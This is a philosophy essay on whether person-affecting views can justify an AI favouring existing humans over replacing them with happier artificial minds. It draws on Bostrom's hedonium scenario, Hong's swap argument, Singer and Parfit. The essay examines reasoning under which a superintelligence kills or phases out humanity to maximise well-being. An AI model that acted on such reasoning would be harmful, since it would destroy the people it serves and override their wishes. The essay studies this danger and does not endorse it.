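# Person-affecting reasons for favoring existing humans over greater impersonal value

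## What would a superintelligence be choosing between?

On a person-affecting view, the moral importance of well-being depends on how a choice affects particular people. Someone who thinks that parents should make their children happy, but have no duty to have extra children merely because those children would be happy, probably holds a view of this kind. The rival, impersonal approach adds up the good in an outcome regardless of whose good it is. Philosophers have debated the two since the 1970s, mostly with examples about family size and the use of natural resources. A harsher example involves artificial intelligence. If artificial minds could get much more well-being than humans do from the same matter and energy, the world with the most well-being might contain no humans, and a powerful AI that aimed to maximize total well-being would have a reason to bring that world about. The question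 is then whether the people already alive have claims strong enough to outweigh the gain.

The best-known version of this scenario is in chapter 13 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose that engineers build an AI far more capable than humans, can give it any goal they like, and tell it to do what is morally right. Suppose also that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true moral theory, so that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI works this out and converts all the matter it can reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. Human brains and computer simulations of them are inefficient ways to make pleasure, so the AI keeps neither, and everyone dies. The AI did what its makers asked, and by hypothesis it was correct about ethics.

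What the AI would choose depends partly on the facts about minds, as well as on the moral theory it follows. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines the same AI discovering that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure, whatever people report about their own happiness. The best possible balance of pleasure over suffering is then zero, which only a world without sentient life achieves, so the AI sets out to exterminate everything that can feel. Bostrom's version is harder for anyone who wants to side with the humans, because an enormous number of happy minds enjoy the world that follows, whereas in Haggstrom's nobody does.

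The humans would lose much more than the rest of an ordinary life, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a rough idea of the difference. The average living person has about 40 years left. If medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The humans would then lose about 35 times as many years, and the loss would be greater still if the extra years were also better.

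### Two instructions

Bostrom calls the instruction to do whatever is morally right "moral rightness" (MR). The case for MR starts from human ignorance about ethics. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and earlier generations approved of slavery and of torture as entertainment. A superintelligence would probably understand such questions better than people do. MR lets it use that understanding, whereas a fixed moral code would lock in the errors of whoever wrote it. If there are no moral truths of the required kind, Bostrom suggests that the AI could shut itself down or follow humanity's extrapolated wishes instead.

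Those wishes are what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had matured together into the people they would like to be. The AI theorist Yudkowsky proposed them as a goal for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted the system to act only where people's wishes largely agree, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen.

Bostrom thinks even an improved humanity might want something morally odious, and his second instruction, MP (for "moral permissibility"), guards against this. Under MP, the AI considers only morally permissible acts and chooses one of these that humanity's extrapolated wishes favor. It shuts down if moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) is false, if part of the instruction has no clear meaning, or if its makers acted wrongly in building it.

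MP looks safer for humans than MR because it only requires the AI to avoid wrongdoing and otherwise to serve them. How much it protects them depends on which moral theories the AI believes. If the AI believes morality consists of a few constraints and leaves the rest open, it has a lot of room to follow human wishes. If it believes morality always requires the best available outcome, then only one act is permissible, barring ties, and MP and MR are equivalent. Bostrom makes this point with the hedonium story, in which the AI follows MP, and he adds that either instruction would put everyone's life at risk.

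### Better outcomes and permissible acts

The hedonium AI relies on two claims, one about outcomes and one about acts. The claim about outcomes concerns impersonal value, which is how good an outcome is overall, regardless of whether it is better or worse for any particular person. The simplest theory of impersonal value is the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Hedonistic utilitarianism takes the total view, measures well-being by pleasure and suffering, and adds the claim about acts, that it is wrong to bring about anything less than the best available outcome.

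Many people accept something like the first claim and reject the second. They think bringing about a better outcome can be optional or even forbidden. If a woman gives a kidney to a stranger, the outcome is usually better, yet few would say that everyone who keeps both kidneys is acting wrongly. If a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others, total well-being may also go up, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon has done something terrible.

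A defender of humanity can therefore either deny that a universe of hedonium would be better than one with people in it, or grant that it would be better but deny that an AI is required, or even permitted, to bring it about. Person-affecting views mostly belong to the first strategy and rights mostly to the second, though a philosopher can use both.

Either way she needs to separate two groups. Existing people are those alive when the AI makes its choice. Possible beings are those who will exist only if it makes a certain choice, and they include future humans as well as artificial minds. Bostrom draws nearly the same line in his 2026 paper, between a person-affecting perspective that considers the interests of existing people and an impersonal one that extends to everybody who might or might not come to exist. (Person-affecting views vary more than this suggests: on a narrow view never being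 created is no loss to anyone, while on a wide view being created with a good life is a benefit.)

It can matter enormously whether we count only existing people or possible people too. Bostrom finds that launching superintelligence at once would raise the life expectancy of existing people if the chance of its killing everyone was below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they can expect without it. He presents this as one perspective among several and leaves the impersonal analysis for another occasion, but says existential risk becomes a central concern there because extinction would cut off all future generations. Impersonal value thus favors human survival in that debate, but weighs against it in the hedonium scenario, where the possible beings with the most to gain are not human.

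### Three options

In a small example, an AI chooses how to use the resources that sustain one living person. The future has two periods, the rest of that person's life and the time afterwards. The AI has three options, with well-being measured in arbitrary units.

| Option | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | The living person gets 100 | A later human gets 100 | 200 |
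| PHASE OUT | The living person gets 100 | Ten artificial beings get 10,000 each | 100,100 |
| KILL | Ten artificial beings get 10,000 each | Ten artificial beings get 10,000 each | 200,000 |

Under KEEP, humanity carries on. Under PHASE OUT, the living person has a full life, no human comes afterwards, and the AI gives the resources to artificial beings. Under KILL, the AI kills the living person immediately, and artificial beings have the resources in both periods. PHASE OUT and KILL are both forms of replacement, which means using the resources that sustain humans to create better-off beings instead.

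The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how much well-being an artificial mind could have or how to measure it on the same scale as a human's. The idea behind the large figure comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which argues that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources and calls such minds super-beneficiaries. In the table, ten super-beneficiaries, each at 100 times the human level, get 1,000 times as much well-being from a given stock of resources as one human would.

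The exact multiple hardly matters on the total view. The order stays the same even if ten artificial beings have only 11 units each, far less than a human has. KILL would then contain 220 units, PHASE OUT 210 and KEEP 200. The multiple does matter to anyone who gives existing people's interests extra weight, because it determines how much extra weight those interests need.

The ranking in the table depends on the artificial beings being conscious. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that they might not be. An AI optimizing for efficiency might leave memory, perception and language out of its digital minds, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or run many minds on shared machinery. If its test for pleasure were wrong, it would fill the universe with processes that feel nothing. KILL would then contain 0 units, PHASE OUT 100 and KEEP 200, which reverses the ranking.

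This should give little comfort. Let *p* be the probability that the beings are conscious, and suppose the AI maximizes the expected total. KEEP is worth 200, PHASE OUT is worth 100 + 100,000*p*, and KILL is worth 200,000*p*. All three are equal when *p* is 1 in 1,000, and above that KILL has the highest expected total. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarian thinking at AI companies, concedes that there is no conclusive proof of feeling in AI systems but adds that experts take the possibility seriously. People who take it seriously today would presumably put the probability above 1 in 1,000 for minds that a superintelligence had designed for the purpose. The example therefore assumes that the beings are conscious and as well off as the table shows, which leaves the question of what reasons there could still be to favor the humans.

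It simplifies in other ways too. The living person gets 100 units under both KEEP and PHASE OUT, as though the prospect of being in the last human generation did her no harm. With only two periods, her lifetime is half of the future, but the real future could be vastly longer. The options also leave out mixtures, such as Bostrom's proposal to set aside the Milky Way for humans and convert the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium.

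### Why the options need separate arguments

On the total view, moving from KEEP to PHASE OUT adds 99,900 units, and moving from PHASE OUT to KILL adds another 99,900, so the two improvements are equally large. Most people will feel that the moves are nothing alike, and the table shows why. The first move leaves the living person no worse off. It removes a later human with 100 units, who is a possible being just as the artificial ones are. The second move takes everything the living person has left.

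An objection to KILL may therefore not apply to PHASE OUT. If everyone has a right not to be killed that no gain to others can override, KILL is impermissible. But PHASE OUT kills nobody, so an AI could respect that right while humanity came to an end over a single lifetime. (It might have to stop people from having children, which could violate other rights.) Likewise, giving infinite weight to existing people's interests would rule out KILL but would not favor KEEP over PHASE OUT, since the existing person gets 100 units from each. A defense of KEEP against PHASE OUT needs a different basis, perhaps people's hopes for their descendants or doubt about whether we have any reason to create happy beings.

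AI Frontiers cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. One researcher's estimate is weak evidence about a whole profession, and it doesn't show what kind of extinction these people have in mind. Someone could look forward to artificial successors, as parents look forward to their children outliving them, and still be appalled by KILL.

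The table can't represent an intermediate case, in which an AI never attacks anyone but takes over the farmland and power supply that people depend on. The living person would again get nothing more, so the numbers are the same as for KILL. Whether displacing people this way is as bad as killing them is a question about rights, and comparing totals can't settle it.

Distinguishing the options also makes clear when the choice between MR and MP would matter. Suppose that humanity's extrapolated wishes favor KEEP. If only one act is permissible, whether KILL or KEEP, an AI under either instruction chooses it. The choices can differ if, for example, KILL is wrong, PHASE OUT is morally best, and KEEP is still permissible. An AI that follows MP then chooses KEEP, while one that follows MR chooses PHASE OUT if MR means doing the best of the permissible acts. But in a note to his chapter, Bostrom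 mentions a version of MR on which an AI faced with several morally right acts takes the one that humanity's extrapolated wishes prefer. That AI would also choose KEEP.

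## Why do impersonal theories favor replacing people?

The total view ranks KILL first because it adds up well-being and ignores who has it. Theories that look at average well-being or give priority to the worst off mostly favor replacement too. In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) gives a short argument that the popular theories of impersonal value all do so once super-beneficiaries are possible.

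### Nozick's utility monster

Hong's argument comes from a short passage by Robert Nozick in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If a monster gets 1,000 units of well-being from a meal that would give a hungry person 10, total well-being is higher when the monster eats it. The same is true of the next meal, and of eating the hungry person, if the monster would gain enough from that. Utilitarianism therefore seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Nozick finds this plainly unacceptable and offers it as a counterexample to the theory.

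Nozick was writing about animals, and he adds that humans may be the utility monsters from an animal's point of view. If people always gain more from killing animals than the animals lose, a utilitarian rule for animals would allow people to sacrifice nearly all of them, which he thinks makes animals too subordinate. This is awkward for anyone who believes that humans may clear a forest of its monkeys because human lives contain more good, since beings with richer lives than ours could clear the Earth of humans on the same grounds.

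Unlike hedonium, the utility monster already exists when we choose. A view that counts only existing people's interests would count the monster's too. The example therefore tests whether huge gains to one being can outweigh the losses of others, but it doesn't settle whether possible beings count.

Nozick asks whether you may kill someone if you immediately create another person who will be as happy as your victim would have been. Total well-being and its distribution stay the same. A utilitarian could object that such killings would frighten everyone else, but Nozick asks what they would be afraid of if being killed and replaced is no loss in itself. On the total view, side effects aside, the killing is neutral if the new person gets exactly as much well-being as the victim would have had, and an improvement if the new person gets one unit more.

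### Swapping one person at a time

Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human could sustain ten artificial beings, each with 100 times as much well-being. These ratios match the earlier table, where a human gets 100 units and each artificial being gets 10,000. He then states a principle called Beneficent Replacement, which says that replacing a happy human in any population with ten of these beings, while leaving everyone else as they were, makes the population better.

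Suppose all the resources in the universe support 100 humans. Replacing one human with 10 artificial beings produces a better world, with 99 humans and 10 artificial beings. A second swap produces a still better world, with 98 humans and 20 artificial beings. After 100 swaps, there are 1,000 artificial beings and no humans. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then this last world is better than the first and every world in between. The same argument applies to a starting population of eight billion people.

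Hong sets aside the uncertainty about whether such beings are possible, to see whether anyone could justify human survival in the hardest case. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked how much of all digital well-being, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity. Many respondents doubted that such minds could appear so soon, and some saw little commercial reason to build them. Those doubts are reasonable for companies in the first decade, but they matter less for a superintelligence whose goal is to produce well-being.

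Each swap is an obvious improvement on the total view, since it removes 100 units and adds 100,000. The average view agrees. The average starts at 100, rises to about 1,008 after one swap and 1,778 after two, and reaches 10,000 when the last human is gone. It rises every time because a swap removes someone from the bottom of the distribution and adds beings at the top. (The average view has troubles of its own. Hong recalls an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit: if the ancient Egyptians were much happier than anyone since, having flourishing children today would lower the average across history and so make things worse.)

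Prioritarianism looks more promising for humans. On this theory a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and humans would be much worse off than super-beneficiaries. A common way to express this is to take the square root of each individual's well-being before adding:

Value = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ

Here *w₁* is the first individual's well-being, and so on for all *n* individuals. A human with 100 units of well-being contributes 10 to the total value, and an artificial being with 10,000 contributes 100. Adding 1 to the total takes 21 more units for the human (from 100 to 121) but 201 more for the artificial being (from 10,000 to 10,201). So when both already exist, prioritarianism does favor the human.

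However, the formula still favors replacing the human with newly created artificial beings. Ten of them contribute 10 × 100 = 1,000, against the human's 10. The formula shrinks the advantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, but it can't reverse it, because it gives the greatest weight to the first units of well-being in a new life. A being that doesn't exist contributes nothing, and its first unit adds 1, as much as raising the human from 100 to 121. A prioritarian could avoid this by giving priority only to people who exist anyway, but that would be a person-affecting view.

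Hong also considers a theory designed to favor the humans, on which well-being above the best human level adds no value. If that level is 100, each of the ten artificial beings contributes 100, so the swap still raises total value from 100 to 1,000.

On critical-level views, each individual contributes their well-being minus some critical level *c* above zero, so a life that is worth living but falls below *c* makes the outcome worse. One human contributes 100 − *c* and the ten artificial beings contribute 10 × (10,000 − *c*), so the swap is an improvement whenever *c* is below 11,100. A critical-level theorist could reject the swap by setting *c* higher, but then the humans and artificial beings would all count as negative, and the best world would be empty. Hong makes this point when he says that someone with so high a threshold should advocate extinction.

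The theories have different implications when the new beings are numerous but not very happy. The last column of the table below shows the earlier case in which each of the ten has only 11 units. The average row assumes that the whole population is either the human or the ten new beings.

| Theory | One human with 100 units | Ten beings with 10,000 each | Ten beings with 11 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
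| Total view | 100 | 100,000 | 110 |
| Average view | 100 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Prioritarianism (square root) | 10 | 1,000 | 33 |
| Critical level of 50 | 50 | 99,500 | −390 |

The average view and the critical-level view both reject replacing people with a crowd of barely happy minds, but prioritarianism accepts it even more readily than the total view does. Under the square-root formula, ten beings with 2 units of well-being each contribute about 14, while one human with 100 units contributes 10. Prioritarianism therefore favors the replacement even though total well-being falls from 100 to 20. So an adjustment to the total view that seems humane can make things worse for humans, and none of these theories protects them against minds that are happier and need fewer resources.

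### Singer and the aliens

Most people would think an argument for a world without humans had gone wrong somewhere, but Peter Singer, one of the best-known living utilitarians, accepts a very similar conclusion. In *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), an interview for Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen presented him with a case borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Aliens are coming to Earth, and they may wipe us out and could be happier here than we are. When Cowen said he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side, Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one."

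Singer first sided with the aliens on the conditions that they were wiser than humans, gave human interests full weight, and had correctly calculated that a better world required us to go. Cowen removed most of these conditions, leaving aliens who were merely happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still sided with them, because their interests would then coincide with the general good, and he denied owing his own species any loyalty above the general good. But he might not know what to do if no common measure of happiness applied to humans and aliens.

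Singer still takes human extinction seriously. When Cowen asked whether it would be less of a tragedy if other intelligent beings lived too far away ever to reach us, Singer answered that the loss would be exactly the same. He thinks extinction destroys a certain amount of happiness, and that happiness elsewhere makes up for this only if it comes about because we are gone. He also thinks people who can't be confident in their calculations should often follow ordinary moral rules instead. That advice would restrain a human who thought she had found a reason to hand over the planet, but it would restrain a superintelligence much less, since the case for giving it the moral rightness target is that it would calculate better than we do.

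Like the utility monster, Cowen's aliens exist before anyone chooses. But Singer (2015) had already applied the same reasoning to machines that humans create in *The Most Good You Can Do*. He wrote that replacing our species with other conscious intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He argued that if intelligent machines killed every living human, the loss would be a very small part of what would be lost if all intelligent life originating on Earth ended.

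Other writers stop short of this. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, discusses three authors who argue that many animals and artificial beings deserve, or will deserve, far more consideration than they get. All three avoid the radical conclusions their arguments seem to support, at least for the near term, and the review suggests that their caution may be unwarranted. Singer's answer is at least consistent with his premises. Whether to accept replacement or give up one of those premises depends on how good the alternatives are.

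### Premises a defender of humanity could reject

Apart from its assumptions about artificial minds, the case for replacement has four main premises: that the well-being of possible beings counts in full, that well-being is all that matters, that "better than" is transitive, and that we ought to bring about the better outcome.

On narrow person-affecting views, possible beings do not count in full, so the happiness the ten artificial beings would have is no reason to create them. A less drastic proposal, *Eigenism* (2026), weights well-being by how connected a new mind is to those who already exist. Trillions of near-identical AIs would then add little, because they would share the credit for whatever they had in common. AI Frontiers recommends this theory as closer to common sense than utilitarianism. One worry is that once the artificial beings existed, humans might be poorly connected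 from their point of view, and the theory's defenders would need to explain why an AI should adopt ours.

Singer once tried to show that a utilitarian need not treat people as replaceable, an attempt Jeff McMahan (2025) examines in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*. In the three editions of *Practical Ethics* (1979 to 2011), Singer defended preference utilitarianism, which tells us to satisfy preferences. Most people strongly want to go on living, and he argued that creating someone new doesn't make up for frustrating that desire. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, then new preferences, created and satisfied for the purpose, should be able to outweigh it too.

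Singer answered that a new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. McMahan replies that if this were true of all desires, satisfying them could never make a life good, only prevent it from being bad. Singer's view would also seem to make having children wrong, since every child will have some unsatisfied desires. Singer avoided this by adding that pleasure, love and knowledge have impersonal value, which can outweigh a child's unsatisfied desires. But if impersonal value can outweigh unsatisfied desires, enough of it in new lives can outweigh one person's desire to stay alive. Singer could avoid this conclusion only by giving desires absolute priority, which would make having children wrong again.

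McMahan's objection looks right to me as an objection to this particular compromise, though I think it leaves Singer a choice rather than refuting him. McMahan also believes that persons are not replaceable, but he defends this on other grounds.

Someone could instead deny that well-being is all that matters. On a pluralist theory of value, human culture or the variety of living things might be worth keeping even if that meant somewhat less happiness. Hong repeats Thomas Aquinas's remark that an angel is better than a stone, but two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone, though Hong himself treats well-being as the only value and gives priority to worse-off groups. Valuing variety would rule out only some of the swaps, because a world with a few thousand humans may be as varied as one with eight billion. A pluralist who values variety could therefore accept nearly the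 whole sequence and object only near the end. Other values might even favor the machines. AI Frontiers describes "accelerationists" who value intelligence and complexity above happiness and also conclude that AIs should replace us.

Rejecting transitivity offers limited help. On some theories, which considerations matter depends on which two outcomes are compared, so every swap could be an improvement even though the final world is no better than the first. But the total view, the average view and prioritarianism all favor 1,000 artificial beings over 100 humans in a direct comparison. And an AI that made every improvement it came across would carry out all 100 swaps even if the final world were no better.

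Nozick denies that we ought to bring about an outcome just because it would be better. He argues that side constraints limit what anyone may do to a person, however much good would result. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) traces these constraints to his idea that people have separate lives and are not means to one another's ends. Hong mentions another non-consequentialist approach, which holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things instead of replacing them with more valuable ones.

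Williams also defends loyalty to our own species. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams's view that being human matters morally, against criticism from Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Someone with this loyalty could side with humanity against Cowen's aliens while admitting that the aliens would make better use of the planet. The implications for an AI are less clear, because an AI isn't human and would need some other reason to take our side.

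Side constraints and loyalty to our species do not change the ranking of outcomes, and all four theories in the table above still rank PHASE OUT above KEEP.

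## Do narrow person-affecting views forbid replacement?

One can challenge that ranking by agreeing with the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of theories about when one population is better than another, uses the slogan to introduce person-affecting views. Narrow views treat never existing as no loss, so they give the AI no reason to create happy artificial beings, and the total view's argument for replacing people fails.

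Narrow person-affecting views do not by themselves show that replacing people is wrong. They forbid KILL only when combined with an extra claim, which some of their supporters reject, and they mostly provide no objection to PHASE OUT.

### Parfit's narrow principles

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, begins with a case much like PHASE OUT. Suppose people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Someone who thinks that most lives are worth living could still see nothing bad or wrong in this if they accepted two principles. According to the Strong Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. According to the Strong Narrow Deontic Principle, an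 act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Parfit thinks both principles are deeply mistaken, though not obviously so.

These principles only identify outcomes that cannot be worse and acts that cannot be wrong. Under KEEP the artificial beings never exist, so KEEP is worse for nobody. It therefore cannot be a worse outcome than KILL, and the AI cannot act wrongly by choosing it. So morality does not require the AI to replace the humans. The same reasoning applies to PHASE OUT, which leaves the living person with her 100 units and is worse for nobody else. KILL does make someone worse off, so the principles leave open whether it is a worse outcome and whether choosing it is wrong.

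Parfit suggests that killing harms someone because the rest of her life would have been good for her, even though having ceased to exist is not a way of being badly off. This would explain why dying is a loss and never existing isn't, although the dead and the never-created are equally absent. Under KILL, there is a particular person whose remaining life would have been good for her, whereas the later human under KEEP will never exist if the AI chooses differently.

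A third principle, the Weak Narrow Principle, does count against KILL. It holds that an outcome is in one way worse than another if it would be worse for people. KILL is worse for the living person, so it is in one way worse than KEEP. But an outcome that is worse in one way can be better overall, and the 200,000 units of well-being in KILL may outweigh the loss. Hong makes this point about weak person-affecting views in general. They allow that each swap of a human for ten super-beneficiaries fails to improve the world in one respect but improves it on balance.

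To condemn KILL, then, a defender of humanity must claim that harming existing people makes an outcome worse and that creating others cannot make up for it. Supporters of person-affecting views disagree about the second claim. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, sorts their views into soft, hard and very hard. Suppose that Nicholas has 100 units of well-being, and that creating Vivianne would reduce this to 99. On a hard view, we must not create her, however good her life would be. On a soft view, we may create her if her life would be good enough, though we never have to. Very hard views also forbid creating good lives if doing so means creating any bad ones.

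KILL is wrong on a hard view. It may well be permissible on a soft view, because the living person loses 100 units and the new beings get 2,000 times as much. A soft view would also permit the AI to spare her, but that protects her only weakly.

Thornley illustrates a problem for hard views with an example suggested by a referee. Everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless you endure the small pain of scratching your finger. Leaving aside reasons unrelated to well-being, a hard view forbids you to scratch it, no matter how many wonderful lives would follow. Most people will find this hard to believe. They may want a view that allows scratches but forbids killing for the sake of possible beings, though such a view would need a threshold for how much harm is too much.

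### Whose well-being counts?

Narrow views also differ about which people count. Under presentism, only people alive at the time of the choice count. Under necessitarianism, only people who will exist whatever we choose count. Under actualism, everyone who actually exists at some time counts, including future people. Greaves thinks that actualism may be the most popular of the three and that presentism has few serious defenders, if any.

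The table applies each version to the three options by adding up the well-being of those who count. It assumes the artificial beings under KILL are different individuals from those under PHASE OUT. Actualism needs three rows because who actually exists depends on what the AI does.

| Who counts | KEEP | PHASE OUT | KILL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those alive now | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Those who exist whatever the AI chooses | 100 | 100 | 0 |
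| Those who actually exist, if the AI chooses KEEP | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Those who actually exist, if it chooses PHASE OUT | 100 | 100,100 | 0 |
| Those who actually exist, if it chooses KILL | 100 | 100 | 200,000 |

Presentism and necessitarianism both rank KILL last and treat KEEP and PHASE OUT as equal. An AI that followed either would spare the living person and then have no reason to prefer human descendants to artificial ones. Presentism also gives it no reason to care how those descendants fare. Greaves objects that a presentist must consider a future full of blissful lives no better than one full of hellish lives if none of the people in either future exist yet.

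A different weakness of necessitarianism is that it protects the living person only while there is an alternative in which the artificial beings never exist. Suppose KEEP has become impossible, perhaps because someone has already set in motion the creation of ten particular artificial beings. The AI can create them after the living person's life is over, as under PHASE OUT, or kill her and create them at once, so that they live through both periods and get 20,000 units each. They will exist whichever option the AI chooses, so they count in full. PHASE OUT contains 100,100 units and KILL contains 200,000, so KILL is better. Greaves makes the general criticism that, under necessitarianism, whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which other options are available.

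Under actualism, whichever option the AI chooses is best. Strong actualism implies that an AI that chooses KILL was required to choose it, and likewise for KEEP. This is useless as advice, and it would be alarming as a rule for a superintelligence, because an AI that killed everyone would have acted rightly by that rule. Weak actualism requires only that an option be no worse than any alternative for the people who exist if we choose it, and all three options meet that requirement.

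Weak actualism can even require killing. *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three possible futures. In the first, 8 billion current humans and a trillion future ones have 1,000 units of well-being each. In the second, the same humans have 2,000 each, served by 10 trillion artificial minds whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each. In the third, the current humans die early with 10 units each, no further humans exist, and 11 trillion artificial minds, including the 10 trillion from the second future, have 10,000 each.

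Weak actualism forbids the first future because the second is better for all the humans in the first. It forbids the second because the artificial minds do so much better in the third that the total for the second future's inhabitants is higher there. It permits only the third, in which everyone alive today dies, because neither alternative is better for the beings who live in it. Presentists and narrow necessitarians choose the second future, with the servants.

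The essay tentatively prefers a two-step procedure based on work by the economist Partha Dasgupta. The first step discards any future that is worse than another with the same number of people. The second step chooses whichever remaining future is best for those who exist in every option. This procedure eliminates the second future and selects the first, in which humanity carries on without artificial minds. But the result is fragile, because adding one artificial mind to the third future means the numbers no longer match. The first step then eliminates nothing, and the procedure selects the second future, the one with the servants.

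All these versions also assume that we can tell which future beings are the people we started with. Thornley's main argument concerns cases in which people split. Anna can either live a life worth 80 units of well-being or, after 70 units, have surgeons divide her brain between two replicas of her body. Each of the resulting people would share all her psychological features and have another 100 units. If these successors are new people, the only existing person gets 70 units instead of 80, and a hard view forbids the operation. Yet Anna seems to have survived twice over, with more to look forward to than before. If the successors do not count as new people, their well-being matters in full. A view that adds up well-being can then require splitting people into a vast number of successors whose lives are barely worth living, as long as the total is higher. Thornley considers compromises, such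 as giving each successor half weight, and argues that they fail too.

If a superintelligence could copy human minds into computers, it might do so on a large scale. Even though it cared only about existing people, it would then have much the same reason to crowd out ordinary human lives as an AI that followed the total view.

### Are different populations comparable?

Hong argues that on strong person-affecting views, any two populations with different members must be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This conclusion could mislead people about KILL.

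Nobody is better off in the world after the first swap than in his world of 100 humans, so on a strong view the second world isn't better than the first. On such a view, the two worlds can't be equally good either. One of the ten new super-beneficiaries in the second world is called Super Siri, and a third world is exactly like the second except that she has 100 times as much well-being. The third world is better than the second, since it is better for her and worse for nobody. If the first two worlds were equally good, the third would also be better than the first. But Super Siri doesn't exist in the first world, so nobody is better off in the third world than in the first, and a strong view cannot rank it higher.

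This reasoning works well for choices about who will exist in the future, such as the choice between KEEP and PHASE OUT. Killing someone who is already alive is different, because populations in this debate include everyone who ever lives. The living person therefore belongs to the population under both KILL and KEEP, and KILL is worse for her. A supporter of a narrow view can say that this makes KILL the worse outcome. Making Super Siri happier would not change that judgment, because the victim would still be killed.

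Some philosophers go further and treat populations as incomparable whenever their members differ at all. Greaves objects that on such a theory, turning everyone's life from bliss into hell would not make the world worse if one extra person also came into existence. Giving this theory to an AI would be disastrous, because the AI could create a single new mind and so avoid the verdict that a massacre had made things worse.

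The obvious repair is to compare two outcomes only by how they affect the people who exist in both. This gives the right answer about KILL, but Parfit shows that it can rank outcomes in a cycle. The numbers below are the ages to which three people live.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

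A is worse than B for Tom and better for nobody, since Dick doesn't exist in B. In the same way, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. Whichever outcome an AI planned to bring about, another would be better. Larry Temkin suggests that the comparison depends on which outcomes are possible. If only A and B are possible, B is better, but if all three are possible, they are equally good. Parfit replies that the goodness of an outcome can't depend on whether we could bring about another. But he allows that the rightness of an act can depend on this, so a supporter of the narrow view could keep Temkin's suggestion as a claim about what we ought to do. In any case, KEEP, PHASE OUT and KILL don't form a circle like A, B and C.

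### Clare's child

The most famous objection to narrow views is the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice affects who will exist. In Parfit's example, Ruth is pregnant, and without a painless treatment her child will die of a disease at 40 instead of living to 80. Refusing the treatment would clearly wrong her child. Clare isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, she makes nobody worse off, because her child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. On the strong narrow principles, conceiving now is no worse than waiting and cannot be wrong.

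Parfit answers the suggestion that Clare harms her child in some other way, or violates the child's rights, by comparing her with Sarah. Any child Sarah could have would have the disease and die at 40. Most of us think Sarah does nothing wrong if she has a child who she expects will have a good life. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly, the reason must be the other child she could have had.

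The problem is much larger for public policy. Suppose a cheap energy policy will cause floods and droughts that kill many people in later centuries. The policy will also change who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations entirely different people will exist. The victims would never have existed without the policy, so the narrow principles imply that adopting it was not wrong.

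This matters for replacement because the AI faces a similar choice, with larger numbers, in the second period of the original table. It can bring about a human with 100 units or ten other beings with 10,000 each. If Clare should wait because a different child would have a better life, it is hard to see why the AI should ignore the better lives of different beings. One could reply that these beings aren't human, but that argument doesn't rely on a narrow view.

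The objection weakens the case against KILL much less. Like Ruth's child, the living person is a particular individual, whose life the AI can cut short or leave alone. Someone persuaded by Clare's case can still think that killing the living person is worse for that person. But they must give up the idea that the well-being of possible beings counts for nothing, so they can no longer assume that it could never outweigh the living person's death.

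David Boonin defends the narrow principle about acts but rejects the one about outcomes. In his example, Wilma conceives a child with a disease or disability to avoid the inconvenience of taking some pills. The outcome is much worse than if she had taken them and had a different, healthy child, but he denies that she acts wrongly. He thinks her choice could be like keeping a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people consider worse than giving it away but not wrong. He is less comfortable saying the same about an energy policy whose toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people 500 years later, but he believes every other solution is worse. A defender of humanity might find his position attractive because it would let her admit that PHASE OUT is better than KEEP but deny that the AI has to choose it.

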